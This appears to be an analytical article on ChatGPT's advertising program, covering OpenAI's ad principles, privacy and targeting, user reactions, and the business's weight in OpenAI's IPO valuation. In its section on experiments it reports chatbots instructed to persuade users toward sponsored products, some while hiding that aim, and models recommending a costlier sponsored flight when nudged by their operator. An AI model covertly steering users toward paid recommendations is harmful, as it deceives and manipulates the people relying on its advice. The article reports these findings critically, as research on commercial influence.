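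| Choice and control | Users can turn off personalization, clear their ad data and always find some way to avoid ads | The settings and the price of an ad-free plan | Whether OpenAI's systems obey the settings |
| Long-term value | OpenAI doesn't optimize for time spent, and it puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue | Almost nothing | What OpenAI does when these goals conflict |

An August study by Emma Lurie and three colleagues found that ads in ChatGPT were clearly separated from the chatbot's text. The researchers created 91 simulated accounts, held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

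That supports only part of the promise of answer independence, because a separate ad could still appear below a biased answer. Researchers could look for bias by asking ChatGPT thousands of questions about tents before and after a tent maker starts advertising, and counting how often the answers recommend that brand. They could then compare the change with that of a similar brand that doesn't advertise. Nobody appears to have published such a test. It would miss subtler changes, such as a slight increase in how often ChatGPT recommends buying things in general.

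Mission alignment is hard to check. Free users who accept ads get more messages than those who refuse them. This could be because ads paid for extra messages, or because OpenAI took messages away from those who refused. Comparing today's free limits with those from before February 9 would help show which happened, although cheaper models could also have allowed OpenAI to raise the limits.

In January, OpenAI committed to "a paid tier that's ad-free", a narrower promise than many subscribers might assume. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* noted that this left open the possibility of ads on other paid plans. OpenAI could put ads on the $20 Plus plan and still keep its word by leaving them off the $200 Pro plan. On its help page, OpenAI now makes a somewhat stronger commitment to ad-free "tiers", in the plural, and a free option without ads.

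### Why critics see a conflict of interest

OpenAI earns more from ads when people send more messages, when it knows more about them, and when they talk about things they could buy. Suppose someone who camps one weekend a year asks which tent to get. The most helpful answer may be to borrow one, but that would probably end the conversation and sell nothing. A long comparison of six tents would create more space for ads, so OpenAI has an incentive to favor it even if no advertiser influences the answer.

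OpenAI says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter its responses. By default, ChatGPT cannot see the ads that appear below its answers. This separation is good protection against an advertiser paying to change a particular answer, but it does not stop OpenAI from favoring a version of ChatGPT that leads to more shopping conversations. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has let ad revenue affect such a choice. Its promise not to optimize for time spent would not prevent it, however, because ad revenue depends more on the number and subject of messages than on minutes.

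For now, individuals pay OpenAI more than ten times as much for subscriptions as advertisers pay it for ads, so it has a strong financial reason to protect their trust. That reason would weaken if ads grew from about 4% of revenue to the 36% OpenAI has projected for 2030. *Advertising Will Change AI*, written by dfewer for the Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC, calls the advertiser a second customer and "the one with the real money", but that is currently wrong about OpenAI.

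The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubts that advertisers will stay content with a labeled box when ChatGPT's strength is its personal conversation. As evidence, it cites Simo's January remark that people might soon be able to question an ad directly. But the mock-up published with that remark shows a sponsored card for holiday cottages, with a button that opens a separate chat with the rental business, rather than an ad inside an answer (Willison, 2026). Willison assumed the advertiser could influence the answers in that chat as much as it liked.

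The New Republic's *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way* also predicts that OpenAI will move beyond simple boxed ads, because the most effective ad is one people don't recognize as an ad. The prediction is based on the history of advertising, and nothing OpenAI has launched so far confirms it.

Anthropic made the most visible attack in its February Super Bowl campaign, with films titled "Betrayal" and "Deception", among others, and the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Anthropic sells a competing product, so it gains if people distrust ChatGPT. The market research firm Forrester points out in *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* that Altman changed his mind about ads, so consumers have little reason to think OpenAI won't change its position again. Forrester says the same about Anthropic's promise to keep ads out of Claude.

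### What OpenAI's trust measures can tell us

OpenAI's main evidence against the critics is its own data on trust. In August, it wrote that its trust measures had "remained strong". This is a weaker claim than the "no impact" it reported in March, because a measure can fall and still be strong. OpenAI has not published the questions, the scores or the groups it compared.

The measured effect on trust could depend heavily on which users are included. In March, fewer than a fifth of eligible users saw an ad on a given day. If trust fell by five points among a fifth of users and stayed the same among the rest, the average would fall by only one point. Free users who strongly disliked ads could switch them off, which would leave a more tolerant group to measure. The low dismissal rates OpenAI reported are also weak evidence that users accept ads, since ignoring an ad takes less effort than dismissing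 it.

A long-running experiment would be much more convincing. OpenAI could keep a random group of users ad-free for a year, then compare their trust, use and subscription rates with everyone else's. It could also borrow from *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for ads in chatbot answers. People in that benchmark choose which of two versions feels more trustworthy and less manipulative, and separately which ad they would be more likely to click. An average satisfaction score could easily hide a conflict between trust and clicks.

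### What has changed since January

OpenAI said in January that it planned to show ads based on the user's current conversation. When the test began in February, OpenAI also used past chats and earlier reactions to ads, and its help page now lists ChatGPT's memory too. The January announcement had mentioned personalization and a way to turn it off, so this change is consistent with the principles as written.

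However, the way OpenAI obtains permission seems to vary. The February post presented past chats as a normal part of the test, with controls for changing the setting. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, described an August privacy notice under which OpenAI would ask users to opt in before personalizing their ads. The notice probably applied to countries where ads were about to launch. Asking first fits the promise of control better, because many people never open the settings.

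Custom audiences, which let advertisers target people on their own contact lists, are a bigger departure. Observers first spotted the feature in mid-May, and it appeared in more accounts in July, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI blocks ChatGPT ad audiences under 25,000 matched users*. According to OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*, advertisers can upload customers' email addresses or phone numbers, which OpenAI matches with ChatGPT users. An advertiser can then show a campaign only to those users, exclude them, or multiply its bid for them by up to ten. If the camping shop's normal maximum bid were $3 a click and it set a multiplier of five, it would bid up to $15 a click for a past customer.

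OpenAI doesn't tell advertisers which people on an uploaded contact list it matched, and it usually deletes the file within 24 hours. An advertiser needs at least 25,000 matched users to target a list or adjust its bids. These rules are consistent with OpenAI's promise to keep conversations private, because advertisers send contact details but receive no chats. They also partly fulfill its February promise of guardrails against narrow targeting.

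But the minimum applies to the list, and the number of people who could see the ad may be much smaller. If 1% of 25,000 matched users discussed camping in a given week, the shop's ad would be relevant to only 250 of them. OpenAI is also less open about this feature with users than with advertisers. The help page for users lists the signals that can affect their ads, but it mentions only advertisers' "targeting selections" and not uploaded contact lists, so a user could read it without learning that a shop can target them by email address.

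OpenAI has also loosened its rules on regulated subjects. In January, it said ads could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". Its help page now mentions only sensitive topics and replaces "health" with "personal health". OpenAI's November policies let approved US advertisers promote personal loans, health insurance and hospitals. These changes don't break any of the five principles, because the January wording was a rule for the test.

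Mistakes in matching ads to conversations could harm users. OpenAI bars ads from conversations that reveal serious financial hardship, but a person asking about loans may only hint that the rent is late. If OpenAI's software missed the hint, it could show a loan ad to someone the rule was meant to protect. OpenAI acknowledges that "No review system is perfect". Search Engine Land's *Study* reported that SE Ranking's July test had found a less serious kind of mistake, with some ads appearing beside unrelated topics.

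In August, OpenAI said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. The Sponsored Agents test that began in September can follow OpenAI's advertising principles if each business's chat remains separate and labeled. OpenAI's policies already let it remove ads that imitate ChatGPT's appearance or voice. Placing a sponsored product in the text of an answer would break the principle of answer independence even with a label, because OpenAI promised that ads would always be separate.

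### Where privacy promises stop

Advertisers can sometimes guess what a customer was discussing without seeing the conversation. Suppose a camping shop runs one ad for parents planning a first trip and another for people whose old tent leaks, and uses OpenAI's option to put a different tracking code in each ad's link. If someone clicks on the leaking-tent ad and orders a tent, the shop knows the customer's name and which ad brought them. It can't be sure what they said, because context hints only guide how ads are matched to conversations. Ordinary search ads reveal similar information, but people often tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search box.

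OpenAI also shares some data to promote itself on other companies' sites. According to its help page on this marketing, it gives partners identifiers that they can match to their own users' accounts, along with facts such as whether a person signed up for ChatGPT's free tier. Users can opt out. OpenAI acknowledges on the page that this counts as "targeted advertising" under some US state privacy laws. The sharing is compatible with OpenAI's promise never to sell user data to advertisers, but it might surprise someone who had read only that promise.

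OpenAI restricts ad targeting more in Europe, probably because of data protection law. It tells advertisers to avoid custom audiences in the European Economic Area and Switzerland while personalized ads are unavailable there. If ads based only on the current chat earned nearly as much per user in Germany as personalized ads did in Britain, OpenAI would have less commercial reason to use people's past chats.

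The NYU Stern center wants regulators to go further by requiring independent audits, making companies separate the teams that work on ads from those that align the models, and banning paid influence over answers. It suggests building on laws such as California's SB-942, which requires disclosure of AI-generated content. That law alone would not solve this problem, because ChatGPT users already know that a machine wrote the answer but can't tell whether anyone paid to change it.

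### What experiments show about ads in answers

In the most detailed experiment, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of ebooks to choose a book from a real catalog, using either a search page or one of five advanced chatbots. The researchers had secretly and randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20% of participants would have picked one by chance.

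Participants chose whether to keep their book or take $1, then chose again after learning which books were sponsored. The last column shows the change in the share who kept their book.

| How participants encountered sponsored books | Chose one | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
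| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Persuasive chatbot, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Persuasive chatbot with instructions to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias received a zero. Most participants scored zero. Only 22.3% of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it had favored.

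None of these conditions matches OpenAI's separate, labeled cards. The closest is the chatbot that listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally, but it mixed them with its other recommendations and didn't label them. Even so, participants chose sponsored books only slightly more often than with the search page, and the difference could easily be due to chance. OpenAI's cards may therefore have little effect on most users' choices. That would be good for trust but less good for advertisers, who pay to change those choices.

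The persuasive chatbot raised the share of participants who chose a sponsored book to 41 percentage points above chance, compared with about two points for the search page. Advertisers would presumably pay far more for that influence than for a card, so OpenAI might be turning down a lot of money by keeping its promise. Labels would not be an adequate substitute for that promise, since more than half of participants still chose a sponsored book after a warning. However, participants had little at stake in choosing an inexpensive ebook, and people may be harder to persuade about a holiday or a laptop.

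Learning about the promotion had a modest effect. Between 30% and 39% of participants initially kept their book, so a five-point drop means roughly one in seven of those who kept it changed their minds. A scandal over ads hidden in ChatGPT's answers might likewise anger many users without driving most of them away.

*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested personalized ads within answers. Participants had trouble spotting the ads and rated responses more highly when the ads were unlabeled, but found the ads manipulative once they knew about them. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) reported that many participants said the AI had influenced their decisions.

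These results weaken the argument OpenAI bases on its trust measures. If people like answers that contain hidden ads until someone tells them about the ads, steady trust scores show at most that users haven't noticed commercial influence, not that the answers are free of it.

In tests without human participants, Wu and colleagues found that most of 23 leading models would recommend a sponsored flight costing about twice as much when the company running the chatbot mildly encouraged them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found similar behavior in a follow-up with 12 models. Its most effective remedy, a short request from the user, reduced sponsored recommendations 47-fold on average across ten open-source models and to zero for two OpenAI models. Anyone who suspects a problem can easily make such a request, but most people in the book experiment did not suspect one.

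Ad blockers could give companies another reason to put ads inside answers. A browser extension may be able to hide an ad in a separate card, but researchers quoted in Adblock Plus' *Ads inside AI* (2026) say that ads within the text would require a new kind of blocker. Adblock Plus has an interest in the issue because it makes ad-blocking software, but the technical point is sound.

### Whether users pay, leave or stay

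Forrester polled 409 users of AI chatbots and search tools in the US, Britain and Canada from February 6 to 9, just as OpenAI began testing ads. In the poll, 83% said they would keep using free versions with ads, and 6% said they would switch to a paid plan. Forrester did not weight the sample to represent those countries, and most respondents were predicting their behavior before they had seen a ChatGPT ad.

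Since then, ChatGPT's weekly audience has grown by about a third, and the paying share has risen from about 5.6% to 8.5%, although OpenAI may not have counted paying users the same way each time. There was no mass departure, but it is unclear whether ads slightly sped up or slowed growth, because OpenAI was also releasing new models and many countries had no ads until August or later. OpenAI has not published cancellation or upgrade rates for people who see ads.

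Free users who turn off ads reach their message limits sooner, and ChatGPT may then give them the choice to turn ads back on or upgrade to Plus or Pro. People who dislike ads may therefore see an offer for a paid plan just when they want more messages.

If just 0.1% of ChatGPT's 1.1 billion free users moved to Plus at the US price, OpenAI would earn an extra $264 million a year, or about 13% of its ad revenue before the holidays. If the 6% in Forrester's poll held for all free users, Plus would gain 66 million subscribers. OpenAI added only about 22 million paying users across all plans in the third quarter, so the share who upgrade because of ads is almost certainly much lower than 6%.

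Ads may also be shown mostly to people who can't afford to avoid them. Lurie's team found that the odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2% for every additional $1,000 in an account's household income, which would mean 64% lower odds for an additional $50,000. The accounts were simulated, and the researchers couldn't explain the pattern. If it holds for real users, the people who see the most ads are the least likely to spend $240 a year on Plus.

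Ads could reduce subscription revenue by drawing people away from Plus. OpenAI says ads help fund higher usage limits on Free and Go, and some people who would otherwise pay for Plus may find those limits sufficient. At US prices, a free user who buys Go adds $96 a year in revenue, while a Plus subscriber who switches to Go reduces it by $144. Before counting ads and computing costs, Go therefore raises revenue only if fewer than 40% of its subscribers would otherwise have paid for Plus. OpenAI has not published this share.

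Users can also leave for another chatbot. Claude has no ads, but Microsoft has run ads in Copilot since 2023, Google began testing them in AI Mode in 2025, and The Media Online's *Advertising is coming to AI chatbots* (2026) describes ads moving into Google's Gemini. People have less reason to switch when fewer large services are ad-free. Forrester expected some users to leave at first if an ad-free alternative cost about the same.

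When a free user leaves, OpenAI loses only $1.67 a year in ad revenue on average, but that user might have become a subscriber. Even a 1% chance of the user paying for Plus for a year is worth $2.40. Showing more ads could therefore raise OpenAI's reported ad revenue but lose it money overall if the ads drove away enough likely subscribers.

Paying customers don't see ads, but they would still have reason to care if ads affected the answers. Willison noted in January that OpenAI's pricing page listed the same advanced model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, for every plan. If subscribers suspected that OpenAI had trained a shared model to favor advertisers, an ad-free plan would not reassure them. Consumer subscriptions bring in about $23 billion a year at their current pace, so losing one subscriber in eleven would cost OpenAI as much revenue as its ads were earning before the holidays.

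## How much the ad business adds to the case for an IPO

At their pace before the holidays, ads account for 1% to 4% of the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI is seeking from private investors, depending on how one values a dollar of ad sales. If ad revenue reaches the $100 billion OpenAI has forecast for 2030, the ad business could be worth more than a third of that valuation today. Anyone who buys the shares for the ad business would be paying almost entirely for future growth.

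### When OpenAI might go public

When OpenAI disclosed its confidential S-1 on June 8, it left the timing of the IPO open. On August 19, CNBC reported that Friar had told staff OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, or sooner if it kept growing fast. According to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026), Friar played down the IPO as "another fundraise" and told staff not to worry if Anthropic listed first.

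In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, and in early November Brockman said that OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027. On December 1, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) narrowed the expected timing to the first half of 2027. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a date.

### Losses, cash burn and the money in reserve

Friar argued in August that the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March let it choose when to go public. OpenAI still has a large reserve, but it is spending money much faster than it planned.

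OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter. For the third quarter, the press has reported both an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion and a loss of $13.5 billion that includes employees' stock-based pay. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) cites the Financial Times for the larger figure. The loss almost certainly grew between the two quarters. The adjusted loss widened in the third quarter, so the $12.3 billion must include costs that the adjusted figures leave out and is not comparable with the $10.9 billion. Relative to sales, the loss fell from about $1.84 per dollar of revenue to $1.35.

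Cash burn is how much more cash a company pays out than it takes in. It differs from the operating loss because stock-based pay adds to the loss but uses no cash, while buying computer chips uses cash immediately but adds to the loss over several years. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) put the expected burn at $45 billion in 2026, about 80% above OpenAI's forecast, and $40 billion in 2027.

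OpenAI burned $8 billion in 2025 and is expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, according to a summary of that report, *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026). It burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which leaves an average of almost $14 billion for each remaining quarter. Revenue for 2026 is on course to beat OpenAI's forecast by about $5 billion, but the burn is on course to exceed its forecast by $20 billion.

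Ads cover very little of this gap. Even if they cost nothing to run, a year of ad sales at the $2 billion pace would cover about 16 days of OpenAI's 2026 cash burn.

A source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet. The source did not say whether all of it was cash, but 杨 puts end-of-September cash reserves at more than $100 billion. At $40 billion a year, $130 billion would last just over three years and $100 billion two and a half. OpenAI could therefore postpone the IPO again if its forecast for 2027 is about right.

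That forecast assumes revenue will triple, from $35 billion to about $105 billion. If the company's run rate starts 2027 at $50 billion and rises by the same amount every day, it has to reach $160 billion by the end of December, though it barely moved in October and November 2026. If revenue only doubles, to $70 billion, and OpenAI spends as much as planned, it would burn $75 billion in 2027, and its $130 billion would last less than two years. Lower sales would save some computing costs, but OpenAI has also signed long-term contracts. Deutscher cites a July report that put its chip and data center commitments above $665 billion.

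Advertising could contribute noticeably to OpenAI's revenue growth in 2027. Ads would supply about a seventh of the $70 billion increase in revenue if they earned the $11 billion that OpenAI forecast in April, but less than a twentieth if they earned $4 billion, which is roughly what the autumn's daily growth implies.

### What private investors have been willing to pay

OpenAI has had to lower its asking valuation this autumn. In mid-September, investors were offering a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). OpenAI then sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. At the end of October, it cut the amount to $20 billion after some investors reduced their commitments (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). The first $11 billion arrived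 on November 6 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and OpenAI was still looking for the rest at the beginning of December.

The $1.25 trillion valuation doesn't include the new money, so OpenAI would be worth $1.27 trillion on paper if it raised the full $20 billion. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to go public at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless the mood around AI improves quickly.

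Part of the problem is the market. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 17.9% between October 6 and November 20, according to a chart in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). The chipmaker Nvidia lost almost half its value. But some doubts concern OpenAI itself. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that investors were frustrated by how little they could see of its finances, and that an adviser to wealthy investors said no clients wanted to take part.

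The correction of OpenAI's company-wide run rate from about $70 billion to $50 billion made this worse. It also makes the ad milestones less convincing, because they are run rates too. An audited figure for ad revenue would probably reassure investors more than a higher run rate would.

Even the reduced valuation of $1.25 trillion is almost 50% higher than the $852 billion valuation in March. The March valuation was about 37 times OpenAI's annualized first-quarter revenue, while the new one is about 31 times annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors are therefore paying less for each dollar of sales, and the valuation has risen because sales have grown. Ads supplied about 5% of that growth in quarterly revenue.

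### Anthropic's listing as a comparison

Anthropic's IPO gave investors a public share price for a company similar to OpenAI. On November 18, Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its proposed range, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026).

Reports of how much Anthropic raised vary from $81 billion to more than $100 billion. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold 1.127 billion shares, which comes to $93.5 billion, or $81 billion without the 147 million extra shares that its banks had an option to buy. The highest figures probably include a private share sale that Anthropic completed at the same time. Anthropic sold about 6% of the company in the public offering. If OpenAI sold the same percentage at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, it would raise about $78 billion, enough to cover nearly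 two years of cash burn at the rate expected for 2027.

Anthropic's shares have been volatile. They closed at just over $97 on their first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), fell below their $83 IPO price on November 24 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*), and had closed at $119.68 by early December (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*). On December 4, Forlini put them 45% above the IPO price.

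That price implies a valuation of roughly $2.2 trillion for Anthropic. The Financial Times had reported $1.4 trillion days earlier, so either its figure was out of date or the shares rose by more than half within about a week. The difference matters because the newspaper also quoted an investor in both companies, who said that "They do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another." OpenAI's valuation is 11% lower than Anthropic's if Anthropic is worth $1.4 trillion, and more than 40% lower if it is worth $2.2 trillion.

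The table compares the two companies using third-quarter revenue multiplied by four.

| Company and price | Valuation | Revenue, scaled up to a year | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current private round | $1.25 trillion | $40 billion | 31 |
| Anthropic, at its offer price | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | 22 |
| Anthropic, early December | $2.2 trillion | $68 billion | 32 |

If Anthropic left out its partners' cut, as OpenAI does, its multiples would be about 24 and 35. At the offer price, OpenAI looked expensive by comparison, which may help explain why it had trouble finding investors in November. At the December price, the two companies cost about the same per dollar of sales.

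OpenAI loses more per dollar of revenue than Anthropic, however. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and took in $2.6 billion more cash than it spent, according to 杨. It reached its valuation without selling ads. OpenAI therefore doesn't need an ad business to go public, but it does need to explain convincingly how it will cover its much larger losses, and ads are part of that explanation.

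### What current ad sales are worth

The simplest way to value the ads is to give them the same multiple as the rest of OpenAI's revenue. A valuation of $852 billion is about 17 times OpenAI's $50 billion run rate, so $2 billion of ad revenue would be worth about $34 billion. At $1.25 trillion, the multiple is 25 and the ads would be worth $50 billion. They make up 4% of the valuation in both cases because this method assumes their share of the valuation equals their share of revenue.

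Another way is to value the ad business as if it were an advertising company. At the end of 2025, Meta was worth roughly eight times its revenue for that year, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, roughly nine times. Smaller companies that depend on ads had much lower valuations, at about four times revenue for Pinterest and just over two for Snap. These multiples have probably changed since the sell-off began in October. At eight times revenue, an ad business with $2 billion in revenue would be worth $16 billion, or 1.3% of $1.25 trillion.

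Applying Meta's multiple to OpenAI's current ad sales undervalues the ad business, which is growing many times faster than Meta's. A fairer method is to estimate the business's annual sales once growth has slowed, apply the multiple to that figure, and discount the result to today's value.

### What the 2030 forecast is worth today

If ads earn $100 billion in 2030 and investors then value the ad business at eight times revenue, it would be worth $800 billion. To an investor who wants a return of 15% a year, that would be worth about $457 billion today ($800 billion ÷ 1.15⁴, for four years), or 37% of $1.25 trillion.

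If ads instead earned $33 billion, roughly Battelle's estimate if they grow as fast as Google did in its early years, the ad business would be worth about $151 billion today, or 12% of the valuation. The next table shows the results for different revenues and multiples.

| Ad revenue in 2030 | Value today at 4 times revenue | At 8 times | At 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $23 billion | $46 billion | $69 billion |
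| $33 billion | $75 billion | $151 billion | $226 billion |
| $53 billion | $121 billion | $242 billion | $364 billion |
| $100 billion | $229 billion | $457 billion | $686 billion |

The required return matters too, though less than the revenue. At 10% a year, the $457 billion becomes $546 billion, and at 20% it becomes $386 billion. An investor in a company whose losses exceed its revenue could reasonably ask for 20%.

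The table also shows that ads don't have to do very well to be worth more than their current share of revenue suggests. To justify $50 billion today, or 4% of the valuation, they would need to bring in about $11 billion in 2030, assuming a value of eight times revenue and a 15% return. OpenAI expected ad revenue to reach that amount in 2027, so it could arrive three years late and still justify the $50 billion.

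The valuation of the whole company is much harder to justify. For $1.25 trillion to grow by 15% a year, OpenAI would have to be worth about $2.2 trillion at the end of 2030. At eight times revenue, that requires $273 billion in sales, almost as much as the $280 billion OpenAI forecast for that year. That forecast included $100 billion from ads, over a third of the total. If ads earn only $33 billion and no other revenue makes up the difference, OpenAI is worth about $306 billion less today, a quarter of its valuation.

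An investor can weigh several outcomes by their probability. Suppose ads have a 20% chance of bringing in $100 billion of revenue in 2030, a 40% chance of $33 billion and a 40% chance of $10 billion. At eight times revenue, the ad business is then worth about $170 billion today, or 14% of $1.25 trillion. More than half of that value comes from the 20% chance that OpenAI meets its $100 billion forecast. The probabilities are only illustrative, but they show why a forecast that is probably too high can still affect the share price.

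Current sales account for little of the ad business's value in either estimate. At eight times revenue, they are worth $16 billion, about 10% of the $151 billion estimate and less than 4% of the $457 billion estimate.

### What these examples leave out

A revenue multiple ignores costs. Investors value Meta at about eight times revenue partly because it keeps roughly 40 cents of each dollar of sales as operating profit, so eight times revenue is about 20 times profit. If OpenAI kept only 20 cents of each ad dollar after paying to run free users' conversations, 20 times profit would be just four times revenue. The value of $33 billion in ad revenue would fall from $151 billion to $75 billion. Doubling the profit margin on ads could therefore add as much value as doubling ad revenue.

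The examples also ignore dilution. When a company sells new shares, each existing share represents a smaller part of the business. OpenAI projected in a July presentation that it would burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to Dina. If it burns $45 billion of that in 2026 and then uses up the $130 billion on its balance sheet, it will still need about $100 billion. If it raised all of that by selling shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, someone who owned 1% of OpenAI before the sale would own about 0.93% afterward, or less if the valuation were lower.

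OpenAI plans to raise some of the money in the debt markets. But the major agencies have not given it a credit rating, which makes borrowing expensive. Steady profits from ads could help with lenders, who care more about reliable income than growth.

### How optimists and skeptics read the ad business

New Street Research, the most clearly optimistic about the ads, expects ad revenue to pass $100 billion in less than four years. If that is right, the ad business could be worth more than $457 billion today. A fund that already owns Anthropic shares might also value a source of revenue that Anthropic doesn't have.

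Some commentators are also optimistic about the listing, though their arguments depend little on ads. Forlini suggests that the rise in Anthropic's shares could help OpenAI if OpenAI improves its performance and times the offering well. The News International's *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026) quotes the Financial Times' view that it is "too soon to say OpenAI has missed its window" to lead the industry.

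EMARKETER's Nate Elliot was right to doubt the 2026 ad target. Landymore questions the strategy behind it, arguing that OpenAI's focus on consumers has been less cost-effective than Anthropic's focus on businesses. An investor quoted in Landymore's article described Anthropic's IPO as a loss for OpenAI, presumably because both companies want the same investors' money.

The argument about cost has some merit, because OpenAI pays for every free conversation. But closing the free version would also remove most of the people who might one day subscribe. As long as OpenAI keeps its free users, ad sales help cover the cost of serving them.

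### What a public S-1 would show

Investors can sue over material misstatements in an S-1, so OpenAI has to be more careful with it than with a blog post. The filing should settle many questions about the company as a whole, but it could leave open some of the most important questions about ads.

| Question | What OpenAI would have to disclose | What it might leave out |
|---|---|---|
| How much revenue has OpenAI earned? | Audited totals, divided into suitable categories | A separate figure for ads |
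| Does revenue include partners' cut? | Its accounting policy for sales through partners | The effect on ad revenue |
| Does it depend on a few customers? | Any customer that supplies 10% or more of total revenue | Its largest advertisers |
| What does it spend? | Company-wide costs, losses and cash flows | The cost of serving free users |
| What could go wrong? | The main risks to the business | How likely each one is |

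US accounting rules require a company to divide its revenue into categories that show how different economic conditions affect it, but the company has some discretion in choosing them. A company normally has to report a business as a separate segment once that business reaches 10% of revenue, profit or assets. Ads made up 2% to 3% of OpenAI's revenue in 2026, so it might be able to include them in a larger consumer category. That would be awkward because OpenAI calls advertising a pillar, and the SEC staff who review the filing before the IPO could ask for a separate number.

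OpenAI won't have to disclose any advertiser under the rule on customers that account for 10% or more of revenue, since even one that bought every ad on ChatGPT would bring in well under that share. A few large brands or agencies could supply half of the ad revenue without appearing in that disclosure. OpenAI would have to mention them only if losing them were a material risk to the company.

OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, would depend partly on how it accounts for free users. Some companies count the cost of free accounts as a cost of revenue, while others treat part of it as marketing because free users may later pay. Suppose OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue in a quarter, spent $4 billion on computing for paying customers and spent $1 billion on free users. Its gross margin would be 50% if it counted the spending on free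 users as a cost of revenue and 60% if it counted it as marketing, but its operating loss would be the same.

The S-1 probably won't contain the $100 billion forecast. US law gives listed companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that prove wrong, but not in an IPO, so companies seldom include long-range projections in their IPO filings. Ordinary buyers may therefore see audited results that private investors lacked in April, but not the projections those investors received.

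### When the S-1 must become public

Under the SEC staff's policy on confidential filings, a company must publish its S-1 at least 15 days before its roadshow, the series of meetings at which it presents the offering to large investors. If the roadshow lasted about a week, OpenAI would have to publish by early June 2027 to list by the end of that month.

Anthropic's S-1 was public by November 6, when Deutscher reported revenue figures from it, and the company priced its shares 12 days later. OpenAI's investors may have similarly little time to study its filing. They can decide in advance which ad figures they need, such as quarterly revenue, the number of active advertisers and the share who return.

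OpenAI must also publish its earlier confidential drafts by the same deadline. The ad business was four months old at the time of the June draft, so comparing that draft with the final version would show how OpenAI's description of advertising changed as sales grew. The SEC usually releases its staff's comments and the company's replies at least 20 business days after the S-1 takes effect, which is too late to help anyone buying shares in the IPO.

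The listing date affects how much the filing can show about ads. Before mid-February 2027, SEC rules would let OpenAI go public with results that end in September 2026, when ads had just passed a $1 billion pace. After that, it would need audited results for all of 2026, including Cyber Monday. From about mid-May, it would also have to include the first quarter of 2027, which would show how much advertisers spent after the holidays.
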